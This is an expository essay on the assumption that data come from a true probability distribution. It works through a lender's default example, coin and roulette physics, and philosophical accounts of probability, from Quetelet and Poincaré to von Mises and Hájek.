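# The true data-generating distribution: what the assumption says, where it holds, and how to judge predictions without it

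## What it means to say that data are sampled from a distribution

In statistics and machine learning (the branch of computing in which programs find rules from examples), the data-generating distribution is a fixed probability distribution that researchers assume their data come from. Under this assumption, every recorded or future case is a random draw from the distribution, which is why a program that has learned the patterns in past cases can predict new ones. Most machine learning theory starts from this assumption, often stated in a single sentence near the top of a paper. People also rely on it without stating it. As Raginsky and Recht point out in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026), anyone who calls a case "out-of-distribution" has already assumed that there was a distribution for it to fall outside.

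### A lender's table

Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants will fail to repay. For each applicant the lender records some features, written X, and later learns the outcome Y, which is 1 if the applicant defaulted and 0 if not. To keep the arithmetic small, let X be a single fact: whether the applicant has missed a payment before. That leaves four possible kinds of case. A probability distribution is a list of the possible cases with a weight for each, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. These numbers are invented:

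| Missed a payment before? | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No | Repays | 0.76 |
| No | Defaults | 0.04 |
| Yes | Repays | 0.14 |
| Yes | Defaults | 0.06 |

A real lender records dozens of features, so the real table would probably have more rows than the country has people, but it would be the same kind of table. A random draw means picking one row, with probability equal to its weight. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, describes the distribution as a static table that stays the same no matter how many rows we draw. The chapter also stresses that this is an odd way to describe a human population, since people affect one another and change, sometimes fast.

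The draws are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every draw comes from the same table. "Independent" means that the result of one draw does not affect the chances in another. In the table above, one applicant in ten defaults (0.04 + 0.06), so under independence the chance that two given applicants both default is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) describes the i.i.d. assumption as standard in machine learning. The formal version of the assumption allows any table, as long as it stays the same from draw to draw.

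The lecture notes *From Gaussian processes to feature learning* (2026) give a practical defence of the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, a stray photograph of a toad breaks "identically" and a photograph that appears twice breaks "independently", so the assumption amounts to working with a clean and well-curated data set. But cleaning only changes the data already collected. A lender can delete every duplicate application and still have ten thousand loans that all went through the same recession.

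The conditional probability P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases that share the recorded features X. Applicants who have missed a payment have a total weight of 0.20, of which 0.06 belongs to defaulters, so their probability of default is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. For everyone else it is 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

### Scoring a prediction

A loss measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. The most common choice is squared error. If the lender forecasts a probability q of default, the loss is (Y − q)², where Y is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 if the applicant repays. A forecast of 30% has a loss of 0.49 if the applicant defaults and 0.09 if the applicant repays.

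The expected loss of a forecasting rule is its loss in each row of the table, multiplied by the row's weight and added up. The rule "30% for people who have missed a payment, 5% for the rest" has an expected loss of 0.080. The lazier rule "10% for everyone" has 0.090. No rule that uses only this one feature can beat 0.080, and the reason takes one line of algebra. In a group where a fraction p defaults, the expected loss of forecasting q is

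p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when q = p, and the second does not depend on q. So the best forecast for each group is the group's own conditional probability, and the remaining term, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty that the recorded features leave. Lecture material from Carnegie Mellon states the general result that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of Y given X. The rule that makes this prediction for every X is the Bayes-optimal predictor. It is optimal relative to the table and the features, but it can still be wrong about many individuals.

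The best decision depends on the loss. If a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, the sensible policy is to turn down anyone whose chance of default exceeds one in six. The lender can work out this policy, too, from P(Y|X). Much of the appeal of a true distribution is that anyone who knew it would have the right input for every decision about Y. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024), Höltgen and Williamson argue that this advantage is one of the things lost if the distribution does not exist, because the various predictors then have no common target.

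Of course the lender does not have the table. It has records, (x₁, y₁) up to (xₙ, yₙ), and for any rule f it can compute the average loss on those records:

(1/n) × [(y₁ − f(x₁))² + … + (yₙ − f(xₙ))²].

Anyone with the data can check this number, but calculating the expected loss requires knowing the distribution. The lender cares about a third quantity, the losses on next year's loans. The standard theory uses the number calculated from the data to draw conclusions about the expected loss, and uses the expected loss to draw conclusions about next year's losses.

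### The law of large numbers

The law of large numbers connects the average over a sample to the expected value under the distribution. Jacob Bernoulli proved its first version in a book published in 1713. Let μ be the expected value of some quantity, such as the loss. For any margin ε > 0, the probability that the average over n independent draws from the distribution differs from μ by more than ε shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the quantity has variance σ² (its expected squared distance from μ), that probability is at most σ²/(nε²). For the lender, whose loans each default with probability 10%, σ² is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. With 10,000 loans, the chance that the observed default rate differs from 10% by more than one percentage point is at most 9%. With 100,000 loans it is below 1%. The real chances are a good deal smaller than these bounds.

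The same reasoning applies to a rule's average loss, provided the lender fixed the rule before looking at the records. A rule tuned to a set of records will look better on them than it would on new ones, so researchers keep some data back for testing and report a margin of error with the test score.

The law of large numbers assumes that there is a distribution and that the draws are independent and all come from it. Without independence, its conclusion can fail. Suppose each year is good or bad with equal chance, and everyone's probability of default is 5% in a good year and 15% in a bad one. Before the year begins, every applicant has a 10% chance of default, so the applicants are identically distributed. They are not independent, because the same year affects them all. As the number of loans made in a single year grows, the default rate will settle near 5% or 15%, not 10%.

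Worse, nobody could tell this from the records of a good year, which would look exactly like i.i.d. draws from a table with 5% in it. Raginsky and Recht hold that probabilistic assumptions of this kind cannot be verified even in principle, and the example shows why that matters in practice. Data can count against the assumption, as they would if defaults bunched up in December. But records that pass every such test are still compatible with a source that will behave differently next year.

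MIT's *Introduction to Machine Learning* says that generalization is impossible without some assumption about the process behind the data, and that seems right. But the assumption need not be i.i.d. sampling. Raginsky and Recht bound the loss on new data by the loss on old data plus a term for how dissimilar the two data sets are. A forecaster who uses this bound must still assume that the dissimilarity will be small, but that assumption is about two actual sets of records, so anyone can check it once the second set arrives.

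### Quetelet and the law behind the rates

People saw distributions behind populations long before computers. Edmond Halley's 1693 table of life expectancy helped people price annuities. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet took the idea further in the 1830s, after the French courts had begun to publish their records. He reported in *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties* that some 7,000 to 8,000 people stood accused before the French assize courts each year, and that the largest number were always between the ages of 21 and 25. According to a passage in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, he marvelled that society paid its debt to the prisons and scaffolds "with a terrifying regularity".

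Quetelet inferred steady causes from the steady totals. In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* he described the "average man", a fictional being who has the average value of every trait in a nation and whose role in society is like that of the centre of gravity in a physical body. Sawyer Sylvester, who translated the study, explains that constant causes such as age, sex and education fix the average, while accidental causes such as individual whim cancel out over large numbers. Quetelet called the probability of committing a crime among people in similar circumstances the "propensity to crime", which we would now write as P(Y|X).

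Quetelet was more careful than his reputation suggests. He did not think that his laws applied to individuals, any more than a mortality table gives the date of someone's death, and he expected the rates to change if legislation and education changed. But he inferred laws from stable averages, and Bernoulli's theorem does not justify that inference. The theorem shows that fixed chances and independent draws lead to stable averages, which can also have other causes.

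His own figures vary more than the theorem predicts. If each year's total had come from independent draws at a fixed rate, with an average of 7,500, its standard deviation would have been about 87 (the square root of 7,500), and the total would rarely have been more than 200 away from the average. If his round numbers are roughly right, a spread of 1,000 means that something in France was changing from year to year.

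Höltgen and Williamson argue that the true conditional distribution of modern machine learning is basically Quetelet's idea applied to narrower categories, which are possible because there is more data now. This is a persuasive account of where the idea comes from, but only a limited argument against the distribution, because a law can exist even if the inference to it is weak.

### Four claims in one sentence

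The modern version turns up in ordinary textbooks. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, explain that training fits a model to the tally of cases in the training set, though ideally "we would like to match the true data-generating distribution". The obstacle they name is that "we have no direct access to this distribution". That it exists goes without saying. Spelled out, the assumption contains four separate claims:

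1. There is a true distribution, with definite weights, whether or not anyone has modelled it.
2. The data in hand are random draws from it.
3. Future cases will be draws from the same distribution.
4. The distribution does not depend on the choices of the person doing the modelling.

Any of these assumptions can fail while others hold. A lender usually learns the outcomes only of loans that it approved, so even if a true table exists for all applicants, its records are not random draws from that table. A recession next year would make the forecasts unreliable even if every past record were a random draw. The lender may also cause the change itself, by charging risky applicants more, which pushes some of them into default. *Classification* flags the major hidden assumption that nothing anyone does with a prediction can alter the outcome, which follows from the table's fixed weights.

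The existence claim is the hardest to pin down. An obvious candidate for the true distribution is the complete tally of all borrowers, past and future, most of whom the lender will never see. Höltgen and Williamson object that this tally can reflect chance. If only three among millions of borrowers share some very favourable combination of features, including high income, and two of them happen to default, the tally puts the probability of default for that profile at 2/3. A sensible lender would want a model to learn the general pattern, in which high earners mostly repay, rather than this figure.

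So a defender of the true distribution needs something that underlies the tally, and what that could be depends on what a probability is. A probability can be the rate at which an outcome occurs in a long run of similar cases, a physical tendency of some set-up to produce the outcome, or a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* raises the possibility that such interpretations are analyses of several different concepts, not rival accounts of one.

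The probabilities also depend on the modeller's choices, most visibly the choice of features. A lender who records income and a lender who records age will assign the same person different probabilities. Defenders of a true distribution can reasonably reply that both lenders can be right, because they are answering different questions about the same table, just as a town can have one average rent per room and another per square metre. This reply is much less convincing for the choice of population. Höltgen and Williamson note that when few people share a profile, its default rate can depend heavily on whether the count covers ten years or twenty. It is hard to see what fact about the applicants would settle whether to include the years of a banking crisis.

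## How casinos and laboratories produce stable frequencies

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, and it comes up red on about 18 spins in 37 whether we count ten years of spins or twenty. A casino therefore doesn't have the lender's problem of choosing which years to count. If anything has a data-generating distribution, a well-kept roulette wheel does. But the wheel and ball obey ordinary laws of motion, so in principle the way the croupier sets them going determines where the ball ends up. The steady frequency therefore needs an explanation, and whatever explains it may be missing from loans.

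### Poincaré's wheel

In *Calcul des probabilités* (1912), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained why a simplified roulette wheel produces stable frequencies. The wheel has no ball, only many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it hard, and a fixed pointer marks the sector where it stops. The result depends on the push, and nobody knows how probable the various pushes are. Poincaré wrote those probabilities as an unknown function, which is why his approach is called the method of arbitrary functions. He proved that, given enough sectors, the probability of red is very close to 1/2 for almost any such function. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) traces the intuition to an earlier treatise by the philosopher Johannes von Kries, who gave no proof.

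The wheel's total rotation is measured in turns, so 7.25 means seven and a quarter turns. The area under the rotation's probability density curve over any range is the probability that the rotation falls in that range. This area divides into vertical strips of width d, one for each sector the pointer passes, coloured alternately red and black. The probability of red is the total area of the red strips.

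Suppose the curve has a single peak of height M. On the way up to the peak, each strip is at least as big as the one before. Take the last strip on the way up, subtract its neighbour, add the next one back, and so on down to the start. The result cannot be negative, because each subtraction removes no more than the step before it put in, and it cannot be larger than the strip it began with. The same is true on the far side of the peak, but with the colours swapped, so the two results partly cancel. The red total and the black total therefore differ by at most one strip, and no strip is bigger than d × M. Since red and black add up to 1,

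|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ dM/2.

The same bound follows from an inequality in *Explicit Bounds for the Approximation Error in Benford's Law* (Dümbgen and Leuenberger, 2007), a study of why so many numbers in tables begin with a 1. No smaller bound holds for all single-peaked curves. For example, if the stopping point is equally likely to be anywhere in three neighbouring sectors, red, black and red, then M is 1/(3d) and the bound is 1/6. The probability of red is 2/3, which differs from 1/2 by exactly 1/6.

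If a wheel has 36 alternating red and black sectors, each sector's width d is 1/36 of a turn. If its rotation follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of one full turn, the peak height is about 0.399. The probabilities of red and black then differ by at most 0.399/36, or about 0.011, so the probability of red is within 0.0055 of 1/2. A spread of one turn is easy to get. A wheel that turns about ten times will have it if the person spinning it can repeat a push only to within 10%.

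The bound gets worse as someone learns more about where the wheel will stop, for instance by filming its first few turns. A sector is 10 degrees wide here:

| Standard deviation of the stopping point | Bound on the distance from 1/2 | Largest actual distance for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 360° | 0.0055 | effectively 0 |
| 36° | 0.055 | effectively 0 |
| 20° | 0.10 | 2 in a billion |
| 10° | 0.20 | 0.005 |
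| 4° | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2° | above 0.5 | 0.49 |

No probability can be more than 0.5 away from 1/2, so at 4 degrees the bound no longer rules anything out. The last column shows how loose the bound is for a smooth curve. Dümbgen and Leuenberger prove that a bell curve's deviation is under 5 in 100 million once its standard deviation reaches the width of one red-black pair, which is 20 degrees on this wheel. The deviation grows quickly as the standard deviation falls below about 10 degrees. Someone who can predict the stopping point to within 2 degrees, in the middle of a red sector, can bet on red and win 99% of the time.

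Poincaré assumed that the slope of the curve never exceeds some limit K, rather than that the curve has a single peak. He showed that the red and black totals then differ by less than K × A × d, where A is the largest angle through which the wheel can turn. He acknowledged that some assumption is unavoidable, since a person who knew nothing about the curve could calculate nothing. Neither version guarantees nearly equal totals if the curve has a spike over every red sector, which a casino could produce by hiding a magnet behind each one. His theorem also concerns what happens as the number of sectors grows without limit, which is impossible on a real wheel. In some versions the speed of the wheel grows without limit instead, and *Less is Different* (2011), a paper on limits in physics, points out that the Newtonian model would then conflict with relativity. A bound for 36 sectors avoids both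 problems.

The pushes need not be i.i.d. One croupier may spin hard and the next gently, and both may tire towards midnight. The argument only needs the curve for the next spin to have one low peak, given everything that has happened so far. Then red has a probability near 1/2 on every spin, and a version of the law of large numbers keeps its long-run share near 1/2. So a fine enough wheel turns erratic pushes into colours that are very nearly i.i.d. I know of nothing that does the same for loans, where a bad year directly raises the default rate.

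The argument needs a probability to start from, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, distinguishes three senses in which a probability might be objective and argues that the method cannot help show that a system's dynamics make its probabilities objective in any of them. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, accepts that the method needs a starting probability and takes it from the degrees of belief that a reasonable person could have before the spin. The physics of the wheel does not seem to yield 1/2 by itself, but it does make the answer insensitive to the starting probability. Two people with very different opinions about the push will agree on the probability of each colour to several decimal places, unless one of them has an opinion that rises and falls in step with the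 sectors, which would be hard to justify because nobody's hand is that precise.

### 350,757 coin flips

A tossed coin works much like the wheel, with half-turns in the air in place of sectors. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a coin launched in exactly the same way landed the same way each time. People can't repeat a toss that precisely, so the randomness comes from the variation in how they toss.

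One side may still be more likely than the other, because the coin may spend more of its flight with that side up. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted that a coin would land on the side it started on about 51% of the time, because a thumb makes a coin wobble as well as turn. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry with an arrow sticking straight out of the coin's face. As the coin wobbles, the arrow traces a circle that usually leans towards the starting side, so that side faces up for slightly more of the flight.

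Diaconis and his colleagues estimated a 51% chance that a tossed coin lands with the same side up as it started. They did this by filming real tosses and measuring the wobble, since counting outcomes would have taken far too long. Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, estimates that telling 51% from 50% takes about 250,000 tosses, which is more than necessary because the gap would then be ten standard errors. Earlier records could not be used because they lacked the starting side. The mathematician John Kerrich, for example, flipped a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads, but did not write down which side was up before each toss.

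For *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023), 48 people filmed themselves flipping 44 kinds of coin a total of 350,757 times, some in sessions of up to 12 hours. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. That is only 2,700 more than half, but nine standard deviations above the number expected from a fair process. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.0%, within 43 flips of an exact half.

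Both figures come from the same flips, and they are consistent. If a coin lands on its starting side with probability p, and heads and tails are equally likely to be up at the start, the probability of heads is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. Someone who cannot see the starting side should therefore give heads 50%. Someone who can see it should give that side slightly more than 50%, and would make about 1.5 cents per dollar by betting on it at even odds. A European casino makes 2.7 cents per dollar at roulette.

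The 50.8% rate also depends on who flips the coin, and individual rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. The lowest, from 1,600 flips, is compatible with an unbiased toss, but the highest, from 2,800 flips, is far above what luck would explain. The four people with the highest rates made 3% of the flips and account for a quarter of the excess over 50%, although the rate among everyone else is still 50.6%. The bias also shrank as people flipped more, perhaps because practice made their tosses less wobbly.

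Bartoš and colleagues first analysed the coin flips as i.i.d. and found that the hypothesis of a same-side bias predicted the data about 10^17 times better than the hypothesis of no bias. Their main analysis, which lets people and coins differ, gives a ratio of 2,359. That is still strong evidence, but assuming i.i.d. flips had inflated the ratio by a factor of more than 70 trillion. The sequence of heads and tails is also not quite i.i.d., because people began each flip from the side on which the coin had just landed, to make the results simpler to record. Heads therefore followed heads slightly more often than tails did.

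### Beating the roulette wheel

A roulette player can learn much more than which side is up, because casinos traditionally keep taking bets for a while after the ball is moving. The croupier spins the wheel one way and sends the ball round a sloping rim the other way. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, set out the physics. On a level table, the ball always drops from the rim at the same critical speed. A player who has timed a few circuits knows how fast the ball is going and how quickly it is slowing down, and so can calculate when it will drop:

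time until the drop = (present speed − critical speed) / rate of slowing.

From that and the speed of the wheel, the player can work out which pockets will be under the ball when it reaches the metal deflectors. Small and Tse treat the bouncing after that as random.

A bet on one number pays 35 to 1, so a player who bets at random on a 37-pocket wheel has an expected return of 36/37 − 1, or −2.7%. Small and Tse timed the ball and wheel by hand, tried to predict the half of the wheel where the ball would stop, and were right 13 times out of 22. Betting on 18 pockets at that rate of success would return 2 × 13/22 − 1, or +18%, which they describe as an expected return of at least 18%. However, 22 spins are weak evidence for that figure. They put the probability of such a result by luck at under 15%, but by direct calculation a random guesser would get 13 or more right about 22% of the time.

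Their other experiment is better evidence that the ball is predictable, though it did not produce a betting return. They used a camera above a casino-grade wheel to compare predicted and actual pockets on 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than chance at the 99% level. The counts for seven of the 37 pockets fell outside the 90% range, compared with about four expected by chance.

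Gamblers had worked out the approach long before. Small and Tse recount that the mathematician Edward Thorp described it in print in 1969 and later revealed that his partner had been Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Thorp found that about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied were off level. A tilt of just 0.2 degrees was enough, because it kept the ball from dropping from a large part of the rim. He claimed an expected return of 15% on such wheels, and 44% with a pocket-sized computer. In the late 1970s a group of physicists took a microprocessor to Las Vegas in a shoe. In 2004 police arrested three people who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones, but they had broken no law and kept the money.

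So a single spin can have several defensible probabilities. For someone who bets before the croupier launches the ball, each number has a probability of 1/37. For someone who bets after the launch with the help of a timer, some numbers are more probable than others, as in the bottom rows of the wheel table. If the casino stopped taking bets at the launch, everyone would be back at 1/37 with the same wheel and ball, so the 1/37 depends partly on when betting closes.

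Casinos also have to work to keep a roulette wheel's numbers coming up equally often. As the story goes, in 1873 an Englishman called Jagger had six assistants log every spin at Monte Carlo for five weeks, found that each wheel favoured certain numbers, and won heavily. The casino moved the wheels between tables, and when he learned to recognise them, it rearranged the partitions between the pockets. Thorp noticed that the more carefully a casino removes such imperfections, the more smoothly the wheel runs, and the easier it is to predict with a timer.

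### Chance set-ups and nomological machines

In the 1960s, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the long-run frequency of heads is a property of the coin together with the device that tosses it. He called any such arrangement a chance set-up. *The chance set-up* (2016), a reissued chapter of his book, defines it as any device or part of the world on which someone could run trials, where each trial has exactly one of a set of possible results. His examples include a piece of radium with a recorder, a pair of mice and their offspring, and a stretch of highway with its drivers.

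That definition doesn't guarantee stable frequencies, since the highway may get a new speed limit. The useful set-ups are those that people can repeat under fixed conditions and that give stable frequencies. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has tried to say what these set-ups need. Her term is "nomological machine", meaning a machine that produces laws. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, she defines it as a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities, which behaves regularly if it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. The solar system is a naturally occurring example. A planet follows an ellipse around the sun only if no other large body disturbs it, and when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the cause turned out to be Neptune.

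Cartwright (1997), in *Models*, extends the idea to probabilities. She starts from Wesley Salmon's argument that a cause can make its effect less probable. If an effect has a strong cause and a weak one, and the weak cause is present only when the strong one is absent, then introducing the weak cause lowers the probability of the effect. Cartwright asks what would have to be in place for these probabilities to have definite values, and answers by describing in detail a machine that Towfic Shomar designed.

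A radioactive source emits an alpha particle once every 15 minutes on average. The source opens into a round chamber that contains a proton. An alpha particle entering the chamber repels the proton and drives it into a cylinder on the far side. A magnetic field alternates between 15 minutes on and 15 minutes off, and while it is on, it bends the alpha particles away through another exit. Whenever the field goes off, the cylinder becomes positively charged for up to half a minute, which pushes the proton back into the chamber for the next round. Cartwright says that in this arrangement the proton ends up in the cylinder with probability about 0.9 if there is an alpha particle, and about 0.1 if the field is on.

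The chamber has to be closed, nothing else may push the proton, and nothing that accompanies either cause may cancel the effect. Cartwright argues that without some such design there are no probabilities. Her own numbers need a small correction. She treats the probability of the effect without the field as equal to its probability given an alpha particle, but a source that averages one particle every 15 minutes emits none in 37% of 15-minute spells. If a trial is one such spell, the probability without the field is nearer 0.6 than 0.9. Salmon's inequality still holds, and the error somewhat supports her point about how exact the arrangement has to be.

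The machine also has to include whoever writes down the results. The statistician Karl Pearson once found large biases in a set of roulette records. According to Small and Tse, these probably came from the lazy journalists he had apparently hired to collect the data, not from the wheels.

In *Probability machines* (2012), the summary of a later chapter, Cartwright argues that probabilities do not hold without a machine to generate them, both in physics and in a labour-market model. Her examples make a good case that nobody should be confident of a probability without some idea of what keeps it stable. They do not establish the stronger claim that there are no probabilities anywhere else. Failing to find a machine does not prove that there is none, and Poincaré's wheel gives stable frequencies even when the pushes are neither fixed nor shielded. Cartwright could fairly reply that the wheel's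 equal sectors and good bearings are the fixed arrangement. Either way, a lender who believes in a stable default rate ought to be able to point to something that keeps it stable.

### Radioactive decay

A better-informed observer can predict coins and roulette wheels better than their frequencies do. Radioactive decay is the strongest candidate for a chance that no information would remove. If a kind of nucleus has a half-life T, the probability that one such nucleus survives for a time t is 2^(−t/T). A nucleus that has already lasted a hundred half-lives has the same 50% chance as a new one of surviving another. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, this probability is all there is to know about when a nucleus will decay, and two identical nuclei can decay a thousand years apart. Decay also needs little shielding, since heat, pressure and chemical surroundings hardly affect its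 rate.

The distribution of recorded data still depends on both the nucleus and the detector. A detector that surrounds the source catches more particles than one beside it, and many detectors miss a particle that arrives just after another. In a footnote, Cartwright goes further and denies that quantum probabilities are probabilities of events that simply happen, because a measurement is a chance set-up whose probabilities depend on the apparatus as well as the quantum state.

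The statistics of decay don't prove that nature is random either. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a deterministic theory that yields the same statistics. In Bohm's theory every particle always has an exact position, and the quantum wave guides it according to a fixed law. A nucleus's decay time depends on exactly where its particles started. The usual frequencies follow if those starting positions have the distribution given by the wave. As with Poincaré's wheel, a deterministic law acts on a spread of starting points, but Bohm's theory requires one particular spread, and his followers disagree about whether they can derive it or must assume it.

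Defenders of objective chance object that in Bohm's theory the motion of one particle can depend instantly on what happens to another far away, which is hard to square with relativity. Experiments on decay cannot settle the dispute, because the two theories predict the same results. If the starting positions do have the prescribed distribution, nobody can find out more about them than can be worked out from the wave, so nobody can beat the odds on a nucleus as Thorp did on a roulette wheel. A bettor would set the same odds on the next click of a Geiger counter under either theory.

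## Probability as frequency and as physical tendency

Anyone who claims that a country's loans have a true distribution of defaults has to decide what a probability is, because the claim means different things under different accounts of probability. Frequentists identify the probability of an event with how often it happens, and propensity theorists identify it with the event's physical tendency to happen. Either way, the distribution would be a fact about the world, which raises the question of which fact it would be for loans.

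### Counting actual cases

The simplest account is finite frequentism, which defines the probability of default in a group of loans as the proportion that defaulted. The English logician John Venn concluded in 1876 that "probability is nothing but that proportion". If a country's lenders made 10 million loans and 1 million of them defaulted, the probability of default is exactly 10%, and the distribution is the table of past cases with each row weighted by its share. This account requires no belief in anything that can't be counted. The shares also obey the basic rules of probability, since they are never negative and add up to 1.

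The philosopher Alan Hájek collected fifteen arguments against this account in *Mises redux-redux* (1996), and he repeats the main ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under finite frequentism, a coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. A coin tossed once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. A coin tossed an odd number of times can't be fair, so the 350,757 flips in the coin experiment would have shown a bias between heads and tails however the coins landed. A fair coin has only about a 0.08% chance of landing heads exactly half the time in a million tosses, so nearly every fair coin tossed a million times would also count as biased.

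The lender has the same problem in any row of the table that covers only a few borrowers. Two of the three borrowers with the rare profile defaulted, so the probability of default for that profile is exactly 2/3, and there is no underlying figure that 2/3 could be a poor estimate of.

Finite frequentism also yields too many probabilities. Hájek points out that he belongs to a class of four objects that also contains the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that his probability of being under seven feet is 1/2. Some proportions are just tallies, but finite frequentism counts them as probabilities anyway. If a bank pools its mortgages with its payday loans, a finite frequentist has no way to say that the pooled default rate is any less of a probability than other default rates.

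A frequentist can reply that counts are all the data anyone has, and that a proportion among millions of cases is precise enough for any practical purpose. This is a good reply for questions about the past. But a lender asks about next year's loans, and the share of past loans that defaulted is a different quantity from the share of next year's loans that will default. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger, 2022) quotes Hájek's own verdict, "good methodology, bad analysis".

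### Von Mises and the endless sequence

Other frequentists went from actual groups to infinite ones. The most careful was Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician who ended his career at Harvard. According to von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the only aim of probability theory is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or the traits of a large population. He represented such a phenomenon by a "collective", an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions:

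- **Convergence.** The share of each outcome in the first N trials settles down to a limit as N grows. The limit is the outcome's probability.
- **Randomness.** The limit stays the same in every infinite subsequence that someone can pick out by a rule. The rule may use a trial's position and the results of earlier trials, but not the result of the trial itself.

MacTutor's examples of permitted rules for selecting trials include taking every second trial, those whose number is prime, or those that follow three ones in a row. Von Mises called the randomness condition the impossibility of a gambling system. In the endlessly alternating sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, the frequency of heads has a limit of 1/2, but a gambler who bets on heads at every odd-numbered toss always wins, so the sequence isn't a collective.

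Loan defaults can fail the condition too. Suppose that lenders in an invented country make 10,000 short loans a year and learn the outcome of each before making the next. As in the earlier example, 5% of borrowers default in good years and 15% in bad years, and over an endless run of years the share of defaults settles at 10%. A lender could select only the loans for which fewer than 10 of the previous 100 defaulted. This rule uses only earlier outcomes, so von Mises permits it. It selects about 97% of the loans in good years and 6% of those in bad years (ignoring the few around New Year), and the selected loans default at a rate of about 5.5%. The lender therefore has a gambling system, so the 10% is still a limit but not a probability in von Mises's strict sense.

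Von Mises's randomness condition cannot allow every rule for selecting positions, because in any sequence some list of positions happens to pick out exactly the heads. In 1938 the mathematician Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist as long as the permitted rules are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But in 1939 Jean Ville showed that for any countable set of rules there is a collective for a fair coin in which heads stay ahead of tails from some point onwards. The frequency of heads still tends to 1/2, and no permitted rule changes that limit, but someone who always bets on heads is sure to come out ahead. With a real fair coin, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails. Alonzo Church's proposal to permit the rules that a computer could follow has the same problem, because there are only countably many computer programs. According to Steeger, most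 philosophers of probability now think that this way of defining randomness has poor prospects.

Von Mises also refused to assign probabilities to individuals. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". Hájek replies that by von Mises's own definition the phrase has no meaning for a million people either, because collectives are infinite.

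The statistician Ronald Fisher arrived at a similar idea through data analysis. He treated a set of measurements as a random sample from an infinite hypothetical population, which is very close to the data-generating distribution of modern machine learning. In *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) admitted that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population "requires a more precise logical specification than ...", and that the same might be said of random sampling.

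### Fifteen arguments and a reply

In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*, Hájek criticizes the infinite version of the theory, which defines the probability of default as the limit that the share of defaults would approach if the loans went on forever. Since no country will make infinitely many loans, the frequentist has to say what would happen in a world where it did, and Hájek doubts that there is any fact of the matter. It is unclear, for instance, what currency the borrowers would be using after ten thousand years. Records can't settle the limit either, because any finite set of them is compatible with any limit. A sequence can begin with a million defaults in a row and still converge to 10%.

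The limit also depends on the order of the cases. Half of the whole numbers are even if we count in the usual order. But if we write them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the share of even numbers converges to 1/4, although every number still appears exactly once. Loans have a natural order by date, but someone could also list them by region or by the borrower's age. Reordering a finite table doesn't change its default rate, but reordering an infinite sequence can change the limiting rate to any value from 0 to 1.

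Hájek's other worry is that the limit may not exist or may be wrong. Suppose a fair coin lands heads once and tails once, then heads twice and tails twice, then four times each, and so on, doubling each time. The share of heads approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of heads but returns to 1/2 at the end of each run of tails, so it never settles. A fair coin could also land heads forever, which would make the limit 1 instead of 1/2. Both sequences are possible, though extremely improbable, and a frequentist who calls them improbable needs a notion of probability that doesn't come from the sequence itself.

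Steeger concedes that the infinite sequence is a poor model of anything real, but argues that frequentists don't need it as a model. The argument uses the philosopher of science John Norton's distinction between an approximation, which is an inexact description of a real thing, and an idealization, which is a separate and perhaps imaginary thing that resembles the real one. As a ball of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer cigar, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. At infinite length the cigar would be a cylinder. But if we reach the same infinite cylinder by lengthening ordinary cylinders, the ratio approaches 2. So the limit of the cigars' ratios describes long cigars well, even though the infinite cylinder does not.

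On this view, the probability of default in a finite group of loans is a limit, taken from some suitable sequence, that matches the actual share of defaults to within a stated tolerance. Any convenient sequence will do, so its order and the odd behavior of other possible sequences don't matter. The tolerance determines whether a given probability is good enough. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 1/2 is good enough for the side on which a tossed coin lands. With a tolerance below 0.01 and a quarter of a million flips, it no longer is, and the statistician has to record which side was up before each toss.

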